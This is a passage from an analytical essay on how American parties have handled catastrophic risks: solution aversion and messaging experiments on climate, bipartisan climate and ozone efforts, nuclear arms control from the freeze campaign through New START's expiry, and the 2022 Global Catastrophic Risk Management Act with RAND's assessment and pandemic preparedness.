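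Republicans also had principled reasons to dislike what a climate policy would require. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy usually proposed for it. In one of their experiments, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy to address the rise. Among Republicans, 22 percent believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market and new technology. Democrats' beliefs did not differ by policy.

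Liberals who favored gun control likewise played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, so the 33-point difference among Republicans is a rough estimate.

Adrienne Kafka and Campbell have since extended the idea from belief to perceived importance. According to Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, which summarizes their work, people who repeatedly hear an issue paired with one side's solution come to disagree about whether the issue matters at all. The word "existential" could therefore backfire, because a danger to survival seems to require drastic action, and a conservative who expects this to mean a much larger government has a strong motive to doubt the danger.

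Solution aversion does not easily explain the timing, though. Republicans disliked taxes and regulation in 1990 too, when they worried about warming as much as Democrats did. The dislike probably began to matter only after leaders had firmly linked warming to those remedies.

Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, ask whether politicians raise and lower polarization over climate change for their own purposes. They coded 1,150 testimonies to Congress from 2013 to early 2017, noting which of nine beliefs about climate science, economics and policy each speaker accepted or rejected. They measured polarization by how closely the speakers resembled two equal camps, each internally united and opposed to the other. It peaked between May and September 2015, during the fight over the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule to cut emissions from power stations. A smaller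 peak came in February 2015, when Congress passed a bill to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Polarization stayed low through Typhoon Haiyan, the severe American cold spell of January 2014 and the release of major United Nations science reports.

Leifeld and Fisher's explanation is that politicians can blame an opponent for a regulation but not for a storm. However, their measure rises when more people take part, so it partly reflects how busy the debate was. They also matched events to peaks by eye. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of floor speeches from 1996 to 2015, found that attention to climate in Congress responded to news stories and outside events. Both findings can be true, since a disaster may get legislators talking without making them disagree more. Neither explains how the gap among voters began, because it was already wide by 2013.

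### What alarming messages do in experiments

The best-known evidence that climate alarm backfires comes from two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley. Their 2011 paper, *Apocalypse Soon?*, starts from the idea that many people need to believe the world is fair and orderly. A forecast in which innocent children suffer contradicts that belief, and denying the forecast is one way to protect it.

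In the first experiment, researchers measured how strongly 97 students believed in a just world and then gave them a news article about warming. Half read a version ending with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one ending with possible solutions, such as new technology. Students with strong just-world beliefs became more sceptical after the apocalyptic version, while those who read about solutions were more open to believing in warming. In the second experiment, which had 45 participants according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, people unscrambled sentences that made the world seem either just or unjust before answering questions about climate change.

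The result is famous partly because it suits people who dislike gloomy campaigning. But with about 48 students in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.4 standard deviations, larger than most effects in persuasion research. The effect also depended on a personal belief, not on party.

Feinberg and Willer later found, in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), that newspaper opinion pieces and public service videos about the environment relied mostly on arguments about harm and care, which tend to appeal to liberals. They then wrote a message about purity, a value that conservatives rate more highly than liberals do, with pictures of filthy water and forests full of garbage. Among people who read it, the difference between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes largely disappeared. Researchers call this change of argument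 moral reframing. The participants answered immediately after reading, and no politician told them that the message came from the other side.

*Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021) reports a field experiment that came closer to political conditions. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers whom Republicans might trust, among them a retired Air Force general. They surveyed 1,600 people and found that Republicans' understanding that warming is real, caused by humans and harmful had risen by several percentage points. The gain was modest, but it occurred in people's ordinary lives, where they were also exposed to rival messages.

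Stronger labels seem to achieve less. In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart gave people news items that used "climate crisis," "climate emergency" or "climate change." The term had little effect on how engaged people felt or what they supported, but "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. In *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?* (2024), Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked 5,137 Americans about the problem, using one of five terms for each person. The familiar terms "climate change" and "global warming" produced somewhat more concern than "crisis" or "emergency." Neither experiment found the harm that critics of alarm predict or the benefit that campaigners hope for.

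By far the largest test is Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which compared eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best intervention depended on the outcome:

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer to home | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6% |
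| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting | None | No increase |

The gloomy message was the most effective at getting people to share it, but it reduced the effort they put into planting trees. This could help explain why alarm is so common, since campaigners can count shares on the day they post but cannot see the lost effort. The effects were also largely limited to people who already accepted climate change, so even the best of these messages would do little to narrow a gap between parties.

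Some Democrats have concluded that they should say less about climate change. Inside Climate News' *Are 'Climate Hushers' Lurking in the Democratic Party?* reports that Democrats were arguing in early 2026 about whether to talk about affordable energy instead, and that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island urged colleagues to ignore the advice. The experiments support neither camp very strongly, because they tested single messages on individuals, while a party that drops a subject for years also changes what the other party has to respond to.

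### Attempts at common ground

In 2003 Republican senator John McCain and Democratic senator Joseph Lieberman proposed a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions, with permits that companies could trade. Republicans had reason to support the design, since a Republican president had signed a similar scheme to reduce acid rain in 1990. The Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 43, with six Republicans in favor. When the two senators tried again in 2005, they got 38 votes.

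McCain kept the policy when he ran for president in 2008. In *Partisan Gap Global Warming Grows*, a Gallup article from that year, Riley Dunlap wondered whether McCain's greener stance would influence ordinary Republicans. The share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming still fell from 77 percent around the time of Gore's film to 59 percent in 2010, and Guber attributes the drop mainly to Republicans. Even a cue from the party's presidential candidate was apparently too weak to outweigh everything else Republicans were hearing. In 2009 McCain himself opposed the Democrats' emissions bill, which passed the House with eight Republican votes and died in the Senate.

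In a 2008 television advertisement, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican former Speaker, sat together on a small sofa in front of the Capitol and agreed that the country must act on climate change. The advertisement contained no accusations and proposed no law, which made it easy for both to appear. But an organization that Al Gore had founded paid for it, and rivals used it against Gingrich when he sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2011. He called appearing in it the dumbest thing he had done in years.

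The Climate Solutions Caucus, which two Florida congressmen founded in 2016, tried to protect its members from that kind of attack. Members had to join in pairs, one from each party, so that neither party could dominate, and by 2018 the caucus had about 90 members. That July, House Republican leaders held a vote on a resolution that condemned carbon taxes as harmful to the economy. Most of the Republicans in the caucus supported it, and only six Republicans in the whole House voted no. Joining the caucus had required very little of members, so membership was a poor guide to how they would vote. Carlos Curbelo, the caucus's Republican founder, lost his seat in the November elections, as did many of its other Republicans, who tended to represent closely contested districts.

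Narrower measures won more support from both parties. In 2021 the Senate voted 92 to 8 for a bill to help farmers and foresters earn money from storing carbon. Its lead Republican sponsor, Mike Braun of Indiana, had helped found a Senate version of the caucus two years earlier. But the largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed with no Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans cut back many of its tax credits without any Democratic support.

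### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol shows that an environmental alarm can end in near-complete agreement. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the planet from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the 1987 protocol to cut production. President Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it in March 1988 by 83 to 0.

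Some of Reagan's officials had resisted the Montreal Protocol. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed helped the treaty's supporters. The remedy was also cheap, and DuPont, the main American producer, had come to support international limits and expected to sell the substitutes. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports a government estimate that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. He also gives estimates that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States more than the country would gain. That year, senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy.

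The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988, when the parties' voters still felt the same about the environment, so perhaps any such treaty would have passed then. The Kigali Amendment to that treaty is a fairer test. It is a climate agreement because it limits hydrofluorocarbons, the coolants that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals and are themselves powerful greenhouse gases. The Senate approved it 69 to 27 in September 2022, with 21 Republicans in favor, a month after the party-line vote on the Inflation Reduction Act. American manufacturers already had substitutes and wanted access to foreign markets, so supporters could defend the amendment as good for jobs and exports without first persuading anyone that warming threatened survival, as one would expect from solution aversion.

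### Whether climate change is existential in the strict sense

When politicians call climate change an existential threat, the phrase is literally accurate for some communities. Much of the Pacific state of Tuvalu lies within about two meters of sea level, and in 2023 its government signed a treaty that gives its citizens a route to live in Australia. It is much harder to establish the strict claim that climate change could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects.

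Ord, in *The Precipice*, looked for ways warming could directly cause an existential catastrophe and found none that seemed likely. Even under extreme warming, some regions would remain habitable and people could still grow food. But Ord could not rule out a mechanism nobody has thought of, and put the chance of such a catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about one in a thousand. John Halstead, in *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above one in 100,000.

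Other researchers think such calculations cover the wrong risks. Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that warming could contribute to collapse indirectly, by causing famine, disease and war at the same time in societies that depend on one another. They complain that scientists have studied warming above 3°C far less than its probability and consequences deserve. Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan (2017), in *Well below 2 °C*, had already proposed a category for warming above 5°C that included existential threats, and estimated about a 5 percent chance of such warming by the end of the century if emissions went unchecked.

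Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp and colleagues in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They argued that research had overused the most extreme emissions scenarios, which now look implausible. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would cause about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That makes 5°C less likely than it seemed in 2017, although the climate could prove more sensitive than expected. Indirect risks remain the main point of dispute, because nobody has a tested model of how famine and migration might lead to nuclear war.

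On present evidence, climate change is clearly a global catastrophic risk, and probably a small existential risk in its own right. Very little of the conflict between the parties is about that distinction. A senator could reject every estimate of extinction risk and still have good reason to cut emissions because of the damage expected at 2.8°C of warming. Yet 36 percent of Republicans told Gallup in 2026 that the effects of warming will never happen.

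## Nuclear weapons: mass alarm, elite partnership and arms control

Hardly any American politician has argued that nuclear war could never happen, but the parties have disagreed about how to prevent it, especially about whether more weapons make war less likely and whether Moscow would keep an agreement. Americans who wanted to reduce the danger tried three different ways of winning support: a mass movement in the early 1980s, private briefings for senators in 1991, and a newspaper article by four former officials in 2007.

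### The freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both halt the "testing, production, and deployment" of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and aircraft built mainly to carry them (quoted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*). Because the freeze was mutual, supporters did not have to hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example. They could also back it without objecting to the weapons their country already had.

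Organizers started with local ballots. In an interview for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, one of them recalled that Massachusetts let citizens put advisory questions to the voters, which gave the campaign "a marvelous tool for educating people" through house meetings, rallies and television spots. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*, the freeze proposal passed in 59 of 62 Massachusetts towns in November 1980, including nearly all of those that Ronald Reagan carried the same day. In March 1982, 88 percent of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. That fall it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, though the movement was always weaker in the conservative South.

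New Jersey's ballot question, reprinted in Macmillan's *Documents 28.2 and 28.3 The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, described the freeze as a first step toward balanced reductions and proposed spending the savings on "human needs and tax reduction." This wording could appeal to both liberals and conservatives.

The campaign also raised alarm about human extinction. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that a nuclear war might end the human species, and doctors toured the country describing what one bomb would do to the city they were speaking in. The campaign also benefited when T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told a reporter that Americans could survive a nuclear war if they dug holes and had enough shovels. In June 1982, about 750,000 people rallied in New York's Central Park.

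Democratic senator Edward Kennedy and Republican senator Mark Hatfield introduced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982. Reagan responded with a rival resolution, which Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reports the White House helped draft for Democrat Henry Jackson and Republican John Warner. It would freeze the American and Soviet arsenals only after both countries had cut them to equal and much lower levels. Reagan argued that an immediate freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. Because almost everyone accepted the danger, supporters of each resolution could recruit members of the other party.

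The House rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in August 1982, then passed a revised resolution by 278 to 149 on May 4, 1983, with about 60 Republicans in favor. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the resolution told American negotiators to pursue a mutual and verifiable freeze and to decide when and how to achieve it. It had no legal force. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had also amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time. Reagan still called it "not an answer to arms control that I can responsibly support," according to Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983). The Senate voted 58 to 40 that October to set the idea aside.

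Three weeks after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. Because the House has only 435 members, at least 80 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. As with the Climate Solutions Caucus, members' support for an easy gesture did not predict how they would vote on money.

### Whether the freeze changed Reagan

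Former activists and historians of the Reagan presidency still disagree about the movement's influence. Some of the timing supports the activists. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield acted, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and told those protesting against it, "I'm with you." In May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. That spring the White House also set up an interdepartmental group to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI*, a history of the movement's response to Reagan's missile defense program. This suggests that officials took the movement seriously.

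Congress had also become harder to manage. In December 1982 it held up money for the MX missile, and *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the movement with inspiring the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history. But the House reversed itself within six months, so the rebellion only delayed the funding.

Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) makes a larger claim, that the freeze campaign created the conditions for Reagan to drop his refusal to negotiate. This overlooks his November 1981 proposal that both sides give up their medium-range missiles, which he made before the campaign reached full strength. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. It offered frightened voters a different remedy, and the campaign lost momentum. The next year he won 49 states against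 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The treaty eliminating medium-range missiles came only in December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow and the campaign had faded.

The movement probably made Reagan talk about peace sooner and more often, and made Congress reluctant for a time to buy missiles without negotiations. The evidence that it led to the 1987 treaty is much weaker, because the Soviet leadership had changed by then. The movement also could not control the political effects of public fear, which helped fill Central Park with protesters and later helped Reagan promote a missile shield.

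### Nunn and Lugar

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners held Gorbachev captive in Crimea during a failed coup. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, went to Moscow soon afterward and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons throughout the coup. Gorbachev said yes, but Nunn was not convinced. The country was breaking up with nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and it was unclear who would guard them or pay the guards.

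Nunn's first attempt to help the Soviet Union failed. He and Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the equivalent House committee, wanted to let the president spend up to $1 billion of the Pentagon's budget on aid, including food, medicine and help with Soviet weapons. The United States was coming out of a recession, and in early November a Democrat won a Senate election in Pennsylvania after urging Washington to look after Americans first. The result alarmed legislators in both parties, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal within days.

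Nunn then began working with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican respected on foreign policy. On November 19 the two senators met Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist whose team had just studied what might happen to the weapons as the Soviet state collapsed. Two days later Carter briefed about sixteen senators from both parties over breakfast. Private foundations had paid for much of the groundwork. The Carnegie Corporation funded Carter's study, and *Case study*, an account of the people behind the program, also reports related grants from the MacArthur and W. Alton Jones foundations.

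The new measure was smaller and focused on transporting, storing and destroying weapons. Nunn and Lugar attached it to a bill that Congress needed to pass to carry out a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Senate approved it by 86 to 8 on November 25, less than two weeks after the first proposal collapsed. President George H. W. Bush signed it in December, making up to $400 million available for work on the weapons.

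The danger hardly changed in those two weeks, but supporters presented it differently. Senators who would not defend foreign aid to their voters could defend destroying missiles that had been aimed at those voters. The smaller sum also helped, so the vote does not show how much the framing achieved by itself. There was also very little public campaigning for or against the measure, so there were no partisan cues for senators to resist.

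Some conservatives objected once the program began spending money. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* argued that it had grown into a Pentagon bureaucracy, had achieved little, and was paying for things such as housing for former Soviet officers. Congress later barred spending on housing, but the charge that the program had achieved little looks much weaker in hindsight. By the program's own count, it eventually helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and to eliminate about 500 missile silos, nearly 200 mobile launchers and nearly 500 submarine launch tubes. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited. Russia might have scrapped some of the older missiles anyway, because it could not afford to maintain them.

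The program lasted in Russia for about two decades, through changes of party in both the White House and Congress. It wound down there because Moscow let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation in 2014.

### Four former officials

On January 4, 2007, the *Wall Street Journal* published "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons" by George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn. Shultz and Kissinger were Republicans who had served as secretary of state, Shultz under Reagan and Kissinger under Nixon and Ford. Perry, a Democrat, had been Bill Clinton's defense secretary. They wrote that relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective," because more states were acquiring the weapons and terrorists might too.

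Peace campaigners had wanted abolition for sixty years, and opponents could always call them naive about the Soviet Union. Nobody could easily say that of Kissinger, who had made his name in the 1950s with a book on how to use nuclear weapons in foreign policy. Republicans who agreed with the four were agreeing with George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, and the four recalled in their article that Reagan had also wanted to abolish the weapons. They also proposed steps that a cautious official could support without believing in abolition, such as giving leaders more time to decide whether an attack was real and securing bomb-making material.

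Most living former secretaries of state, secretaries of defense and national security advisers endorsed the vision, and retired statesmen in Britain, Germany and elsewhere published similar appeals. Both 2008 presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, spoke in favor of a world without nuclear weapons. Obama made it official policy in a speech in Prague in April 2009, and that September the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution supporting the same aim.

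Later in 2007 Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, and John Deutch, a former CIA director, called disarmament a fantasy in the same newspaper. Both had served under Democratic presidents, and they doubted that American cuts would persuade any state to abandon its own program. The disagreement did not follow party lines, which helped keep the subject respectable in both parties. But the four authors held no office, and their endorsement of a distant goal did not commit any senator to anything. The first real test of political support came when Obama needed 67 Senate votes for a treaty.

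### What a treaty cost in 2010

New START, which Obama and Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with inspections to check the numbers. Its cuts were moderate, and Kissinger, Shultz and three other Republican former secretaries of state publicly supported it. The Senate still approved it by a much narrower margin than earlier nuclear arms treaties.

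| Agreement | Year of Senate vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on medium-range missiles | 1988 | 93 | 5 |
| START I | 1992 | 93 | 6 |
| START II | 1996 | 87 | 4 |
| Nuclear test ban | 1999 | 48 | 51 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | 95 | 0 |
| New START | 2010 | 71 | 26 |

Republican presidents negotiated every treaty on this list except the test ban and New START. Republican senators may trust a Republican president more than a Democratic one to deal with Moscow, and Democrats have seldom voted against arms control, whoever proposed it.

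Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, who negotiated for the Republicans, wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years, and wrote to Senate leaders that the treaty would not limit his plans for missile defense in Europe. Kyl voted against the treaty anyway, as did McCain. Thirteen Republicans, led by Lugar, voted for it. The deal paired a limit on deployed weapons with a long program to renew the arsenal, and that program has continued after the limit ended.

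Lugar lost the 2012 Republican primary to Richard Mourdock, who attacked him for working too closely with Obama and cited the treaty. Voters had other complaints about Lugar, who was 80 and no longer owned a home in Indiana. But any Republican considering sponsoring the next treaty could see that Lugar's experience in arms control had not protected him.

### The treaty expires

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years in 2021. Two years later, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, and inspections did not resume. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if Washington did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but by January his attitude was "If it expires, it expires," according to Arms Control Today's *Trump on New START* (2026).

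New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no binding limit on American or Russian deployed strategic weapons. American officials objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or China's growing arsenal, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The day before it expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China. Kimball (2026) quoted this remark in criticizing the administration in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*. Opponents of an extension also believed that the limits kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026).

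Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators in 2010, drew the opposite conclusion from China's growth. She told senators that Russia could quickly load stored warheads onto existing missiles, and that the United States would then face Russian and Chinese buildups at once. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Asked in February whether the two governments had an informal deal, a State Department official replied, "I know of no such agreement" (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026).

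In Congress, Democrats introduced resolutions calling for a follow-on treaty and no increase in the deployed arsenal, while two senior House Republicans wrote that they were ready to help Trump "modernize arms-control approaches." A January poll by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that Nunn co-founded, found that Americans across party lines wanted to keep limits with Russia. This agreement put little pressure on politicians, probably because few voters rank nuclear war among the country's main problems. In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

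### When the rival does not agree

The first attempt to control the bomb had shown that even an American consensus would not produce a treaty by itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt during the war to consider international control. After Hiroshima, the idea became American policy. On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that its members faced "a choice between the quick and the dead," in a speech that Lewis-Jones quotes. Truman had chosen Baruch partly because the Senate trusted him, and Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy, supported the plan.

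Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, from uranium mines onward, and that no great power be able to veto the punishment of countries that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, so Soviet leaders would have had to admit inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. The Soviet Union replied that all countries should first ban the weapons and destroy them within three months, which would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. In December a United Nations commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

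Sears used these negotiations as a main case in his dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He argued that no world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They fail to agree when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat." In his account, three things affect whether they agree: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups have over those they need to persuade, and what leaders believe about the danger. In 1946 the balance was about as unstable as it could be, because one side had a nuclear monopoly that both expected to end.

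Other scholars explain the failure differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, emphasize ideas about time, because accepting an existential warning means accepting that humanity's time may be finite. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* points to the appeal of deterrence. If nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, living citizens get most of the benefit, while much of the risk falls on later generations and other countries. That would help explain why governments kept the bomb even after they accepted the danger.

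Rivals can reach a deal even when they distrust each other. Belfield cited the control of anti-missile defenses as an example of successful cooperation. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build very few of them. By then the two countries had arsenals of comparable size, and each could check on the other by satellite, so neither had to take the other's word. Baruch's plan had offered the Soviet Union neither equality nor a way to verify American promises from a distance.

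China's position today is closer to the Soviet one in 1946. It has several hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia have several thousand each, so it says they must cut their arsenals first. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi Jinping called nuclear weapons a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity and said that countries should ban and destroy them all, according to Kommersant's *Путин, Си и Трамп* (2026). He, Trump and Putin repeated Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the meeting "a historic embarrassment." Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

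## Pandemics and the 2022 American law on global catastrophic risks

A government can prepare for a pandemic without a rival state's agreement, so the political obstacles are mostly domestic. With support from both parties, Congress has passed a series of pandemic preparedness acts, beginning in 2006, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which covers pandemics and several other dangers that could set back civilization.

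### A short act inside a long bill

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the catastrophic risk bill on June 23, 2022. Peters chaired the committee that would review it, and Portman was its senior Republican. COVID-19 had by then killed about a million Americans, which made it easier to argue for preparing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, which supported the bill, called governments "woefully unprepared" for major disasters.

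The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) gives the official reasoning that such catastrophes are unlikely and hard to foresee, but severe enough to justify planning. The committee approved the bill on August 3 by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Republican John Cornyn and Democrat Maggie Hassan became cosponsors three days later, and Republican Michael McCaul had already introduced a version in the House. Bill trackers at ProPublica (2022) and LegiScan (2022) list no floor vote on either bill.

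Supporters instead moved the text into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for six decades. Nunn and Lugar had likewise attached their program to a bill that had to pass. In the Congressional Record (2022) for October 11, the act is one subtitle of a much longer text, just after provisions for an online portal of reports to Congress. The House passed the final defense bill by 350 to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11, and President Biden signed it on December 23. Those votes covered $858 billion of defense policy, and no member of Congress cast a recorded vote on the catastrophic risk act alone.

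The enacted text, in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, limits existential risk to dangers that could cause human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's definition because it excludes a permanent collapse that some people survive. Global catastrophic risk covers anything that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale." The act's examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, threats from emerging technologies and "sudden and severe changes to the climate." The act does not name AI, although the committee had mentioned it. The climate phrase does not mention causes or remedies, so a Republican could accept it without accepting a carbon tax.

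The act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for the work. They must consult other departments and send Congress an assessment of the risks within a year, then another every ten years. They must also add an annex to federal disaster plans that explains how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The planners must assume that power, transport and hospitals have failed, that state governments are largely out of action and that the military cannot do much to help. The aims listed in the U.S. Code include "non-reliance on government relief," which suits conservatives, and arranging relief with allied countries.

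The committee's stronger version would have required the president to set up an interagency committee within 90 days, report on whether plans to keep the government running were adequate, and publish the response strategy. The final law contains none of these requirements. It gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and it provides no money.

### RAND's assessment

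The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND, a research organization that runs a policy center for the department, to do the assessment. The deadline was December 23, 2023. RAND published the result ten months late and announced it in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published research on six dangers and concluded that human activity had been increasing global catastrophic risk and would probably increase it further over the next decade.

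| Danger | Likelihood, as RAND summarized it | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Same or lower |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Same or lower |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Higher |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Higher |
| Severe pandemic | Natural ones will increase; little evidence on engineered ones | Higher |
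| AI | Deeply uncertain | Higher, by an unknown amount |

The act asked for expert estimates of the combined risk over thirty years. The risk from natural hazards over that period is simple to calculate. It is about 0.2 percent for a supereruption and about one in 300,000 for the impact of an asteroid 3 kilometers wide. The risk from human dangers can't be calculated this way. Willis and colleagues explained why they did not focus on probabilities, and their summary gives the direction in which the risk is changing but no combined figure. Omitting that figure is defensible when published estimates of one danger range from almost nothing to over 80 percent, but it gives a legislator little help in dividing a budget among the six hazards.

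Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, highlighted that RAND considered 2°C of warming catastrophic for some regions but not for the world, and did not identify climate change as an existential risk. Pielke welcomed this assessment and warned against letting concern about climate overshadow other dangers. But RAND also said that warming above 4°C could be catastrophic, so its assessment is less reassuring than Pielke's summary.

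Willis and colleagues found little evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe. They thought AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, and might leave humans without power over their own affairs. Their table of possible responses includes pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. They searched the research literature in September 2023, before the release of nearly every AI model now in wide use. The act does not require another assessment until the end of 2033.

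### Preparedness before and after COVID-19

Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Congress passed in December 2006 with hardly any opposition. The act put one senior official in the federal health department in charge of medical emergencies. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that may never have a commercial market, such as those for anthrax. President Obama signed a renewal in 2013 and President Trump signed another in June 2019. By then, some of the act's authorities had been expired for almost nine months, which few people outside the field had noticed.

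COVID-19 drew everybody's attention to pandemics, and at first the parties acted together. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the $2.2 trillion CARES Act, which sent money to most households. Claremont McKenna College notes that Gallup's approval rating for Congress peaked at 36 percent around the time it was paying out such relief. A year after the CARES Act, Democrats passed another $1.9 trillion without a single Republican vote.

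Opinion on COVID-19 split by party early in the pandemic. In July 2020, Pew found that 85 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to the population's health. The parties also came to disagree over whether the virus had come from a laboratory, and over masks, school closures and vaccine mandates. These measures restricted voters' own lives, which stockpiling vaccines does not.

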